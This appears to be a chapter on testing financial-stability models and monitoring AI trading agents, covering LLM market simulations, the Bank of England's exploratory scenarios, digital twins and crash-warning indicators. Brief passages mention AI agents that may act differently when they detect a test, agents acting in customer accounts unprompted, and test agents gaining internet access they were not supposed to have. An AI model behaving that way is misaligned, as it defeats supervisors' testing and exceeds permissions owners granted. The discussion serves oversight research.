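Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some modellers considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. In his view, a model is valid if it meets stated requirements for its intended use, even if it is not true. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had applied a similar standard to nuclear waste, asking only that a model be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate.

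The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Oreskes and colleagues accept that models are useful for exploring "what if" questions and for finding out which data are most needed, and that evidence can support a model to varying degrees. They object mainly to the word "validated", because it suggests that the checking is over.

Stating a simulation's purpose helps, because some purposes require much less of a model than others. A model that gets the size of every crash wrong by half may still show correctly which of two trading rules makes crashes smaller. But a crash model has to describe conditions for which nobody has data, and stating the purpose does not supply that data. Bridge engineers also lack data on the load that would break a new bridge, but they can calculate it because they have broken many steel beams in laboratories and steel behaves the same way in a bridge.

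### Two models that fit equally well

Suppose 400 agents trade in a market where no price fall in the past ten years has exceeded 5 per cent. In one model of this market, a falling price never causes the agents to sell. In the other, they all sell once the price has fallen more than 8 per cent, and their sales push it down another 20 percentage points.

| First shock | Total fall if agents never sell | Total fall if all sell past 8% |
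|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 9% | 9% | 29% |
| 12% | 12% | 32% |

The two models fit the ten-year record equally well, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. A modeller who is 90 per cent sure of the first model at the start should still be 90 per cent sure after ten years of data, or after a hundred if the market stays calm. Better statistics would not help. Averaging the models according to the modeller's confidence in each would not help either, because it gives a fall of 11 per cent after a 9 per cent shock, which is wrong under both models.

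A limit of 6 or 15 per cent would fit the record as well as 8 per cent does. The modeller can learn from the record only that if the agents have a common limit, it is above 5 per cent.

### What each check can establish

The simplest check of the program is to simulate the selling loop with 400 identical agents and see whether the 5 per cent shock grows to 25 per cent, as the formula requires. Oreskes and colleagues call this bench-marking. It catches programming errors but gives no information about real markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the word "validate" for a check not much stronger than this. It simulates a company's AI agents with illustrative numbers, including an assumption that a trigger raises the chance of a catastrophic transfer from 0.5 to 10 per cent. The simulation can show that the theory's conclusions follow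 from such assumptions, but not that real agents behave that way.

Checking the parts of the simulation is more informative. A tester can show an AI agent a 9 per cent fall that never happened and record whether it sells, which would distinguish the two models in the table within minutes. Counting how many shares each agent sells would also settle the dispute between the modellers who both arrived at an f of 0.002. However, the agent may detect that it is being tested, and it may act differently among different agents. In the experiment by Saxena and colleagues, Gemini was steady among copies of itself but followed trends among trend followers. Measurements may also not hold at a larger scale. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of hydrologists, who measure how easily water passes through small rock samples and apply the figures to blocks that can be kilometres wide. Economists do something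 similar when they measure price impact on ordinary trades and apply it to a crash.

Economists also check whether a simulated market has the statistical patterns of real ones. *AIvilization v0* (2026) mentions two commonly used patterns, heavy tails (extreme price moves are more common than under a normal distribution) and volatility clustering (large moves tend to follow large moves). A simulation without these patterns is probably missing something. But many mechanisms can produce them, and both models in the table would pass this check if the shocks to the market already had these patterns.

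A harder test is to reproduce crashes the modellers left out when tuning the model. Suppose a wrong model has a 30 per cent chance of matching any one crash by luck. It would match three in a row only 2.7 per cent of the time, so passing a three-crash test would be good evidence. But if the modellers try 50 wrong versions, each with the same independent chance, at least one will pass about 75 per cent of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many versions failed.

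Past crashes are also a poor test of LLM traders, which took no part in them and may have read about them in training. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) had 30 simulated traders read 283 European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates, then compared their disagreement with real market reactions. A match by chance is much less likely with 283 events than with three crashes. But the model may still remember what happened after some of the conferences, and few of them are likely to have caused anything like a crash.

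When several models agree, people trust the result more. The formula that Ross and colleagues used for traders' errors shows how much more they should. If ten models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.5/10 + 0.5, or 55 per cent of a single model's. Two independent models would reduce it to 50 per cent. Models of market crashes often share assumptions about who buys when prices drop, so ten of them may reduce the error less than two independent models would. Disagreements between models are often more useful than agreement, because a modeller can trace each one to the assumption behind it.

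### Small experiments in a live market

A prediction is more convincing if the modellers make it before anyone knows the answer. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, suggest working in two stages. They first looked for a design that made LLM agents reproduce the results of two well-known studies of human cooperation. To reproduce one of these, in which people punish selfish behaviour partly to show that they can be trusted, the agents needed individual personalities and the ability to reason about others' thoughts. The researchers then simulated new conditions with the same design to make predictions that others can test on people.

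In a market, the second stage could be a small intervention. If someone sells enough to push the price down by 0.1 per cent, the selling loop increases the total fall to 0.1/(1 − Nf) per cent, which is 0.5 per cent if Nf is 0.8 and 0.4 per cent if Nf is 0.75. A supervisor could in principle measure the feedback this way without causing a crash. But if the price also moves at random by about 1 per cent while the loop runs, the supervisor would need about 400 trials to tell these two values apart with reasonable confidence.

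This would not help with the models in the table, because small pushes produce no extra selling in either one. The supervisor could look instead at the shares of small companies, which fall by 9 per cent much more often than the whole market does. If the agents hold on to those shares during such falls, a common limit of 8 per cent becomes less likely. The agents might still behave differently when the whole market falls at once.

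### Reporting every model that fits

Modellers can also keep all the models that pass the checks and report the range of their results. For a 9 per cent shock, the two models in the table give a range of 9 to 29 per cent. This is too wide to set a bank's capital, but it may be enough for other decisions. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that freezes agents' sell orders after a 7 per cent fall. In the first model, the rule has little effect because the agents never sell in response to falls. In the second, it prevents or at least delays a further fall of 20 percentage points. The rule looks worthwhile under both models, unless it has harms they leave out, such as blocking sales an owner urgently needs to make.

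The range includes only the models that somebody thought to build. It also depends on details that modellers may not regard as assumptions, such as the wording of a prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether their results hold when such details change before they draw conclusions. It cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg that calls validation the central challenge for this type of simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes validation methods as still at an early stage and lists repeated runs with varied prompts among the checks that researchers use. In its own simulation, LLMs make only the strategic decisions and fixed rules run the market. The paper makes claims about patterns rather than exact figures.

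### Language models in place of people

Many researchers want to use LLMs as cheap substitutes for human participants. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira argues that economists can run experiments on LLMs instead of people if LLMs trade like people, and should otherwise find out how LLMs do trade.

The first answers were discouraging. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, repeated a classic experiment in which people often produce bubbles. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5 per cent a round and a share pays 0.7 on average, so a share is worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, and the experimenters buy back every share at that price after round 30. Henning and colleagues ran markets of 20 copies of the same LLM, using six models in turn, and compared them with 19 markets of people. Ouyang and Sui later used almost the same market, with 20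 rounds, to test other models. The table gives the typical gap between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap:

| Traders | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| People (average price in 19 markets) | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |

Henning and colleagues tested six models, and none produced bubbles close to those in the human markets. The models' traders used less varied strategies than people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept the price well below 14 for a while, to an extent that never happened in the human markets. Henning and colleagues warn against using LLMs in place of people, even for pilot studies.

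del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, were more hopeful. They used two markets in which six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds. Apart from a small random term, the price in the first, speculative market follows the same formula as in Saxena and colleagues' market, so a forecast that everyone shares nearly comes true. The second works like a market for farm produce:

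price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

In the farm market, too, the price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60. But if everyone forecasts 70, the price is 50.5, because farmers who expect a high price grow too much. People usually settled near 60 within ten rounds there, but often kept swinging in the speculative market. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to settle in the farm market, and GPT-3.5 took about 25. Like people, both models followed trends in the speculative market but not in the farm market.

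However, GPT-4 needed to see at least three of its earlier answers to settle down, and never did so when it could see only one. The researchers focused on the memory setting that best matched human behaviour, so the match is partly the result of tuning. The models' strategies were again less varied than people's.

Later work has found closer matches in some respects. In Saxena and colleagues' market, the model Qwen3-14B produced bubbles about as large as people's, but they formed in 6.6 rounds on average instead of 15.6 and took longer to burst. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that LLMs consistently reproduced the direction of the main effects in an experiment on people, but did not reliably reproduce their size. LLMs may be good enough substitutes for people to show what kind of failure is possible, but not how large it would be.

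*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes that LLMs tend to capture only the most typical part of the range of human behavior. Giving each one a personal history widens the range, but the results can depend on the exact wording. Without enough variety, a simulation can miss contagion. In the earlier example of 100 funds with different selling limits, replacing every limit with the average eliminated the whole chain of sales. Adding more agents doesn't solve this. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) describes MarketSim, a simulator with 15,000 LLM participants, but 15,000 similar traders can still leave out the unusual ones who start a run.

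### When the real traders are language models too

Much of this objection disappears if the real traders are LLM agents, because the tester can simulate them with the same program that trades in the market instead of using an LLM to imitate a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure to produce bubbles like those of human traders doesn't matter if the tester wants to know what a market of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents would do.

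But the tester needs to use the same model version and settings as the firms. The two Llama models in the table have similar names and the same developer, yet one produced severe bubbles and the other almost none. Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its step-by-step reasoning, which a firm might do to save money or time. A simulation that was accurate in January could therefore be wrong in February without anyone noticing a change in the market.

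Firms also keep their agents' instructions secret, and these can matter as much as the model. A supervisor may get round this without seeing the instructions by asking each firm to run its own agent through a set of price falls and report only how much the agent sold. The supervisor would then have to trust the reports or check some of the runs.

A supervisor who knew exactly how every agent behaves would still need to know how many of each kind are trading. Suppose there are 400 agents and two models. Agents that use the first model never sell when prices fall, while those that use the second have an f of 0.0025. After a 5 per cent shock, the total fall is 8.3 per cent if 160 agents use the second model, 25 per cent if 320 do, and has no limit if all 400 do. A supervisor could learn the mix by requiring firms to report which models they use. This is ordinary data collection and much easier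 than predicting human panic. People will still trade alongside the agents, though, and the old objection still applies to them.

### A digital twin of the financial system

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden suggested that central banks might use a digital twin of the financial system to simulate how its participants interact. She credited Mike Hsu's essay *Cybernetic Financial Stability Monitoring* for the idea. A digital twin is a simulation that its operators keep updating with data from the real system. Engineers already use them for machines. In *Say Hello to My Little Friend*, deRitis (2025) argues for using them in finance, replacing fixed scenarios with continuously updated replicas of individual customers and firms.

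Central banks are still far from being able to simulate the whole financial system. According to the Bank of England's *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy*, no single model fully captures how shocks spread through the financial system to the rest of the economy, so its staff must combine partial models, firms' reports and assumptions. The BIS's Project Danu has explored a digital twin for a narrower field, the risks that climate change poses to finance, but even there the data come from many outside sources that differ in format, coverage and quality.

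Continuous updating would deal with several of the problems above. A twin could track how many agents use each model and what they own, and unlike the mortgage model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it would not go years without new estimates. Its operators could also forecast a small outcome every day, such as how much agents will sell after a 1 per cent fall, and compare the forecast with what happened. In a year they would have about 250 results, enough to notice quickly when agents had changed.

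But updating alone would not distinguish between the two models in the earlier table, because both fit every day without a fall of more than 8 per cent. The twin could therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong about the crash. Jet engine makers can learn from thousands of similar engines, including some that failed, but there is only one financial system. Traders who learned the twin's predictions might also act on them, whereas an engine doesn't change its behaviour in response to its twin.

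A twin would be more informative about crashes if it contained the firms' actual agents, because its operators could then test them in a simulated 9 per cent fall after every update. Firms would have to either hand over working copies of their trading systems, which they may well refuse to do, or run the simulations themselves and report how their systems responded.

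## Exercises in which firms play their own responses

A supervisor who can't get working copies of firms' trading systems can still ask the firms what they would do. In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenarios, many kinds of firm say how they would respond to the same shock, and then to one another's responses.

### How the rounds work

The exercise runs the selling loop in rounds, but firms also report what they would buy, borrow or lend, and the organiser updates the supply of credit as well as prices. These reports replace the selling rules that a modeller would otherwise have to assume.

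Comparing the firms' answers can reveal a problem before anyone has estimated a price. Suppose three funds each need £10 million by tomorrow and plan to borrow it from the same bank, which is willing to lend £10 million in total. Each fund would pass if tested alone. By comparing the funds' answers with the bank's, the organiser can see that the funds are £20 million short in total and will have to sell something.

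Two rounds can be enough to estimate a feedback loop if firms respond in the same proportion each time. In the market of 400 agents, the price falls by 5 per cent and then by another 4 points, so an organiser could calculate that each fall is 0.8 times the last and that the total will be 25 per cent. But some firms may sell only after a fall of 10 per cent, and the first two rounds would not reveal them because the price has fallen by only 9 per cent. If firms understate their sales by a fifth, the second fall is 3.2 points and the estimated total drops to about 14 per cent.

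### Fifty firms and a ten-day shock

The first exercise ran from June 2023 to November 2024. According to the Bank of England's final report (2024), around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. The participants accounted for over 60 per cent of trading in gilts (British government bonds).

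In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hits markets for ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the gilt crisis of autumn 2022. The extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, about as much as at the start of the pandemic. A mid-sized hedge fund also defaults. The shock is therefore broader than either of those crises, but its designers still used past events as a guide.

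In the first round, most firms reported their losses and actions day by day, while banks reported how they would lend and trade. The Bank's staff checked the answers against their own model, scaled them up to cover firms outside the exercise, and looked for incompatible plans. They then used the answers to design a second round, in which corporate bonds fell further and borrowing was harder, and asked whether this changed anyone's plans.

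### Plans that did not fit together

The largest mismatch concerned repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo as one way to meet urgent cash needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. The banks had the money and were mostly willing to renew existing loans, but they worried that borrowers might default. The mismatch did little damage in this scenario because few funds needed the extra cash. If the funds had held smaller reserves, they might have had to sell assets at short notice.

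Firms also misjudged initial margin, the deposit that a clearing house requires against future losses. The median bank or broker that dealt directly with a clearing house expected an increase nine times as large as the clearing house projected. Many had extrapolated from earlier crises, but the clearing houses had already raised their requirements to allow for those crises and needed little more. This time the error made firms prepare for too much. The Bank of England warned that the same method could make them prepare for too little after several calm years.

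A test of one firm would have missed both mismatches, because each plan was sensible given what the firm believed about the others.

### Refilling the buffers

The exercise also found that one market could seize up. Many pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy gilts partly with borrowed money so that the schemes' assets rise and fall with the cost of future pensions. When gilt prices fall, these funds must provide more collateral. In 2022 they sold gilts to raise it, which lowered gilt prices further, until the Bank bought gilts itself. Regulators then pushed the funds to hold larger buffers.

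In the exercise the buffers worked, and the funds met the demands for collateral without selling gilts. They then asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to refill the buffers. Many schemes raised money by selling corporate bonds, just as other firms were selling them too:

| Seller | Planned sales of sterling corporate bonds |
|---|---|
| Pension schemes and LDI funds | £4 billion |
| Insurers | £1.5 billion |
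| Investment funds, for other investors | £1 billion |
| Banks, from their own holdings | £1 billion |

Banks normally buy bonds from clients and hold them until other buyers appear. In the exercise, they were willing to hold about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. About £3 billion of bonds went unsold. When the Bank lowered the price further in the second round, firms cut their sales by only about £0.2 billion, partly because many pension schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell. A few more investors agreed to buy, but about £2 billion of bonds remained unsold. Others said they would need weeks or months to study the market before buying.

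This is an interaction failure, since selling some bonds to refill a buffer is prudent for any one scheme. It also complicates the case for buffers, because a buffer protects its owner from the first shock, but many schemes rushing to refill theirs at once can pass the shock to a different market.

The Bank found no sign of a selling loop in corporate bonds, because lower prices did not leave firms needing much more cash. It also did not find the price at which all the bonds would sell, since the exercise ended with orders still unfilled. The exercise therefore showed the kind of failure and its conditions much more clearly than its size.

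### A result that aged quickly

The gilt market withstood the scenario, but narrowly. Sales reached 70 per cent of the amount banks were willing to take on before charging more. If the markets in which banks hedge their gilts had deteriorated severely, that amount would have shrunk, and the same sales would have equalled 130 per cent of it.

The reassuring result for gilts was already doubtful when the Bank of England published it, because the calculations started from firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then lending more cash than they borrowed in the gilt repo market, but by the time the final report came out, they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their lending to hedge funds in this market by a tenth during a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts. That would more than double the sales in the exercise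 and exhaust the banks' willingness to buy.

Slow rounds make this problem worse. The first round of the Bank of England's exercise began in November 2023 and the second came after an update in June 2024, according to its *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. The whole exercise took 17 months to cover ten days of trading. The Bank plans to use what it learned to build its own simulations, so that it can update the findings without repeating the exercise. This would be quicker and cheaper, but it would bring back some of the modelled behaviour that the exercise was meant to replace.

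### The second exercise

The Bank of England launched its second exercise, on private markets, in December 2025. These markets include private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank or a public bond market. The Bank says companies backed by private equity owe up to 15 per cent of British corporate debt and employ more than two million people. Supervisors know less about these funds than about banks, so asking the funds directly is particularly useful.

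The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year recession scenario, which 46 participants received in June 2026. Trade breaks down, technology components run short, and British output falls by 4 per cent. Inflation peaks at 7 per cent, the Bank's interest rate also reaches 7 per cent, and British shares fall by 35 per cent. After the first round, the Bank will tell participants how the others acted in aggregate, and participants may then revise their answers. Claims Journal reported on 21 October that the first round was nearly over. The final report is due in early 2027.

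Slow rounds matter less here than they would in a test of fast trading, because a fund deciding whether to extend a loan during a long recession has months to think, as its staff do during the exercise. Lyon (2026), in *Private credit firms draft in City advisers*, reports that participants may also use outside advisers. Firms might well hire the same advisers in a real five-year recession. In a test of a ten-minute crash, using advisers would make the responses artificially calm, because firms would have no time to consult them in a real one.

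AI is still one of several options for the third exercise. If the Bank chooses it, speed will be a problem, because AI agents could act many times before a firm's staff finish reading the scenario.

### Outages and simulated attacks

The first exercise left out operational incidents, such as a computer failure, although the Bank asked firms about them. Many firms expected such incidents to have no material financial effect, but non-bank firms most often named computer systems, internal processes and outside suppliers as weaknesses. Several pointed out that asset managers increasingly hire other companies to process their trades, and that a surge in trading could overwhelm a supplier with many clients. The same problem arises in the earlier example of three funds and a single bank, except that the limited resource there is cash rather than staff time.

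Other exercises focus on such breakdowns. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, hired testers attack a firm's live systems as real attackers would. In the Bank's SIMEX exercises, staff from many firms and authorities rehearse their response to a shared crisis. SIFMA's Quantum Dawn is a similar rehearsal of a cyberattack for the securities industry. The Bank's cyber stress tests examine whether firms could restore important services in time. CBEST has a large advantage over the others because it tests how the machines respond, not only how people expect them to respond.

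Testing each firm's defences separately can't show how one firm's response affects the others. Suppose ten banks all exchange payments directly, which makes 45 links, and each bank cuts its link to any other that reports a breach. One breach closes 9 links. Three breaches close 24, more than half, although seven banks are unharmed and every disconnection is a sensible precaution. A joint exercise could reveal this if banks were allowed to disconnect and the others then had to explain how they would make their payments.

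Governments are planning exercises with AI as the attacker. Kommersant's *G7 готовит план «смоделированных ИИ-атак» против крупнейших банков* (2026), a Russian report based on the Financial Times, says G7 finance ministers are working on simulated AI attacks against their countries' largest banks. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed that they had agreed to hold exercises on advanced AI, but the article gives no date, scenario or list of banks. In Britain, Business Quarter reports that an exercise being prepared will examine how financial authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once.

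These exercises could uncover failures in how banks and authorities interact when under attack, but they would show how the banks' trading agents react to one another only if the organisers included those agents as participants.

### When staff answer for an AI agent

Even without AI, people may not do what they say they would. The Bank of England cautions that in a real crisis, decision-makers at banks might buy fewer bonds than they said. Pension and LDI funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis, while in the exercise all the non-bank firms together planned to sell £4.7 billion. A large drop is credible because LDI funds now borrow much less, but nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to firms being optimistic about what they would do.

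Borio and colleagues had warned that firms may also have reasons to misreport. The Bank reduced those reasons by not grading individual firms. It could also check some answers about loans, because both the borrower and the lender took part. It could not check planned sales on the open market this way, because they had no identified buyer whose answer could be compared with the seller's.

A more basic difficulty with AI agents is that a firm's staff may answer honestly and still be wrong about what an agent will do. Wang and Saxena's model Luna, for example, did not react to falling prices but usually sold after an unsourced report. A manager who had seen Luna keep its shares through several price falls would probably have told the Bank that it would do so again.

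*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators have questioned banks on whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of the relevant agents do not belong to the banks, so an exercise that invites only financial firms would have nobody to represent them. According to Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, customers have given agents their passwords, and some of these agents appear to have acted in accounts without being prompted.

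One improvement would take little extra work. Each firm's staff would predict what their agent will do in the scenario, then run the agent through it and report both results. If staff predict sales of £10 million and the agent sells £60 million, the supervisor learns that the firm badly misjudged its own agent, even before adding up the market's total sales.

### Connecting the real systems

A more ambitious exercise would connect firms' actual agents to one simulated market. The organiser would supply the opening shock and the news, the agents would send orders as they do to an exchange, and the simulation would calculate each new price. The organiser would not choose the path of prices afterwards, and could repeat the exercise with hundreds of different opening shocks.

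Speed would no longer be a problem. Suppose 50 agents each make a decision every four minutes over ten trading days of eight and a half hours, or 1,275 decisions per agent. If each decision takes ten seconds and the agents work at the same time, the ten days take about three and a half hours to run. If each decision costs 1p, an invented figure, one run costs about £640 and a thousand runs cost about £640,000.

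Preparation would probably cost much more, because an agent may depend on its firm's risk limits, internal data and news services, and the firm would have to copy or simulate all of them. The firm would also have to make sure that no simulated order could reach a real exchange. Such safeguards can fail, as they did in July 2026 when agents that OpenAI was testing gained internet access they were not supposed to have.

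Firms would also worry about revealing their strategies. Anyone who watched an agent's orders through a few hundred simulated crashes could learn, for example, that it sells everything once the price falls by 8 per cent. A rival could then sell just before that point, or try to push the price down to it. Keeping each agent on its owner's computers would protect the program but not the orders. If only two firms took part, each could even work out the other's orders by subtracting the effect of its own orders from the price. With 50 firms, each would learn only the combined orders of the other 49.

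Firms could hide their orders from the organiser too. Suppose A, B and C want to sell 10, 20 and 30 shares. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one firm adds to its report and the other subtracts:

| Firm | True sales | A and B agree on 45 | B and C agree on 80 | A and C agree on 15 | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +45 | | +15 | 70 |
| B | 20 | −45 | +80 | | 55 |
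| C | 30 | | −80 | −15 | −65 |
| Total | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The organiser learns the correct total, which is enough to set the price in a simple market, but nothing about any one firm. If the total looks strange, the organiser does not know which firms to ask. In the first exercise, talking to individual firms was an important way to catch mistakes and find out why firms acted as they did.

A firm might also connect a more cautious agent than the one it uses. To detect this, the organiser could replay a recent trading day and compare the agent's trades with the firm's records. This would catch a crude substitute, but not one that differs only in a crash. The private markets exercise is also voluntary, and firms with the most valuable or most embarrassing agents have the strongest reason to stay away.

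People would still need to take part, because in a real crisis they can switch their agents off. In the earlier market of 500 agents, each of 100 agents bought as forcefully as each of the other 400 sold, and a 5 per cent shock grew into a fall of 12.5 per cent. If every owner switches their agent off, the fall stops at 5 per cent. But agents that buy in a falling market lose money, so their owners may be the first to switch them off. If only those 100 agents are switched off, the remaining 400 turn the same shock into a fall of 25 per cent.

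## Live monitoring and early-warning indicators

Live monitoring looks like a good supplement to scenarios, or even a replacement for them, because it covers the real agents in their real numbers. Supervisors do not have to guess which owners will switch off their agents, and the agents cannot notice a test because there is none. In *Supercomputers could generate warnings for stock crashes* (Krieger, 2013), scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory called it trivial to track every trade on every American stock exchange in real time. They wanted to warn regulators before a crash, as a yellow flag warns racing drivers to slow down.

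This can work only if something measurable changes before the failure, early enough for someone to act.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in a 2009 review that many systems do change in a recognisable way. Near a tipping point, where a small push can move a system into a very different state, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down. A simple model is:

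x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, and φ is the share of that distance that remains one step later. If the noise has variance σ², the variance of x settles at σ²/(1 − φ²):

| φ | Share of a disturbance left after five steps | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.8 | 33% | 2.78σ² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26σ² |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3σ² |

A monitor can therefore check for rising variance or rising autocorrelation. Autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the one before it, and in this model it equals φ.

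The selling loop slows down in the same way. With 100 agents, the third wave of sales lowers the price by less than 1 per cent of the first fall. With 400 agents, it takes 21 waves for the falls to become that small. A supervisor could notice the market taking longer to settle without knowing f.

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes experiments in which researchers found these signs in yeast, cyanobacteria and a whole lake, which they compared with a neighbouring lake. But in each case the researchers had good reason to expect a tipping point, and they pushed the system towards it gradually.

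Other sudden changes give no such sign. A large outside shock can tip a system that was nowhere near its threshold. In some models of animal populations, variance falls before a collapse. A change can also begin in one place and spread, similar to contagion, to places that were not close to tipping by themselves. Even when slowing down occurs, it may appear in only one part of the system. In one model of juvenile animals, adults and predators, it appeared only among the juveniles. A supervisor who watches share prices could likewise miss a change in lending. Sometimes a system also slows down without tipping.

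The market in which every agent sells after an 8 per cent fall would also give no warning, because smaller falls cause no extra selling.

### Looking only at the collapses

Researchers often test warning signs on past collapses, which can make a useless sign look good. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population under constant conditions, so that it was never approaching a tipping point. The population still died out by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more before these collapses than in the runs as a whole. A stable population can collapse by chance only through a rapid series of losses, which raises both measures.

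Someone who studied only the 266 collapses might conclude that the indicators had predicted them. Boettiger and Hastings compare this reasoning to that of a prosecutor who argues that a suspect must be guilty because few innocent people would match the description, even though several may match it in a large city. Researchers can avoid this error by counting how often the indicators appear when no collapse follows.

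Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues examined autocorrelation and variance in 115 years of the Dow Jones index in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016). Autocorrelation showed little or no rise before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but variance rose strongly before all four. The whole record contained 16 periods of strongly rising variance. Five came before the four large crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were false alarms.

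In the simple model, variance rises about fourfold if φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, or if φ stays at 0.5 and the noise variance quadruples. Only the first change raises autocorrelation. Guttal and colleagues therefore concluded that growing shocks, rather than an approaching tipping point, had probably caused the crashes. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* argues instead that markets have tipping points and that changes in the network of links between markets can give a warning.

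Guttal and colleagues measured variance over windows of 500 trading days. Windows that long could help with a crisis that builds over years, but not with a crash that takes minutes.

### The dispute over VPIN

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara designed a faster indicator called VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders, who tend to trade in the same direction. If the losses become too large, market makers withdraw and the price can collapse.

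*Optimal Execution with Dynamic Order Flow Imbalance* (2014) describes the calculation. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, usually a fiftieth of a normal day's trading, and averages the imbalance over the last 50:

VPIN = average of |buys − sells| / bucket size

A "buy" is a trade that the buyer initiated. If a bucket contains 300 buys and 700 sells, its imbalance is 0.4.

According to strategy+business' *Predicting “Flash Crashes”*, VPIN's inventors calculated afterwards that it had reached some of its highest levels in recent history an hour before the 2010 Flash Crash. A Berkeley group that the SEC had asked to investigate also found strong signals before the crash.

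Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disagreed, finding that VPIN predicted short-term volatility poorly and peaked after the crash. They attributed most of its predictive power to a mechanical link with trading intensity. The readings also depended on where the count began, and they had to try 10 to 15 starting points before they could reproduce the original results.

An extreme example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose trades arrive in alternating runs of 1,000 buys and 1,000 sells, and each bucket holds 1,000 trades. If the count starts with the first buy, every bucket is completely one-sided and VPIN is 1. If it starts 500 trades later, every bucket is balanced and VPIN is 0.

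Easley replied that the critics had done a different, though reasonable, analysis. The two sides still disagree, according to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026). *Modeling bid and ask price dynamics with an extended Hawkes process* (2022) reports that a measure of how quickly traders respond to market changes also peaked late, rising immediately after the crash and reaching its highest level the next day.

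The critics have the stronger case on the 2010 crash, because a warning calculated afterwards, with settings that can move the peak, is weak evidence that the indicator would have helped at the time. A fairer test would fix the settings in advance and count every alarm over several years.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms if crashes are rare. Suppose a crash occurs on 1 day in 1,000, and an alarm goes off before 90 per cent of crashes and on 5 per cent of other days. In 100,000 days:

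| | Crash | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, are right. With 250 trading days a year, a regulator would receive about 13 alarms a year and see a crash once every four years. For half of the alarms to be right, false alarms would have to occur on fewer than 1 in 1,100 ordinary days.

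Real indicators may do worse. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings set a variance-based alarm to detect 90 per cent of approaching transitions in a simulation, which resulted in a false-alarm rate of 49 per cent.

The Dow Jones record contains eight crises in 115 years, so an alarm on a random date would have about a 7 per cent chance of preceding one within a year. Nine of the 16 signals in that record were correct, a much higher rate, but Guttal and colleagues counted a signal as correct even if the crisis came years later. They counted one signal in 1926 and 1927 as a warning of the 1929 crash. Rising variance does seem to contain some information about crises, but little about their timing.

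Whether a regulator should act on an alarm that is usually wrong depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a timely response saves £100 million in a crash. Acting on an alarm then saves about £1.8 million on average, which would justify slowing trading for an hour if that costs £1 million, but not closing the market if that costs £20 million. People who have checked 50 false alarms also may not look closely at the next one.

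### Monitoring the agents themselves

A supervisor could also monitor the agents directly instead of inferring their state from prices. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve analyse the limits of this approach. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real systems.

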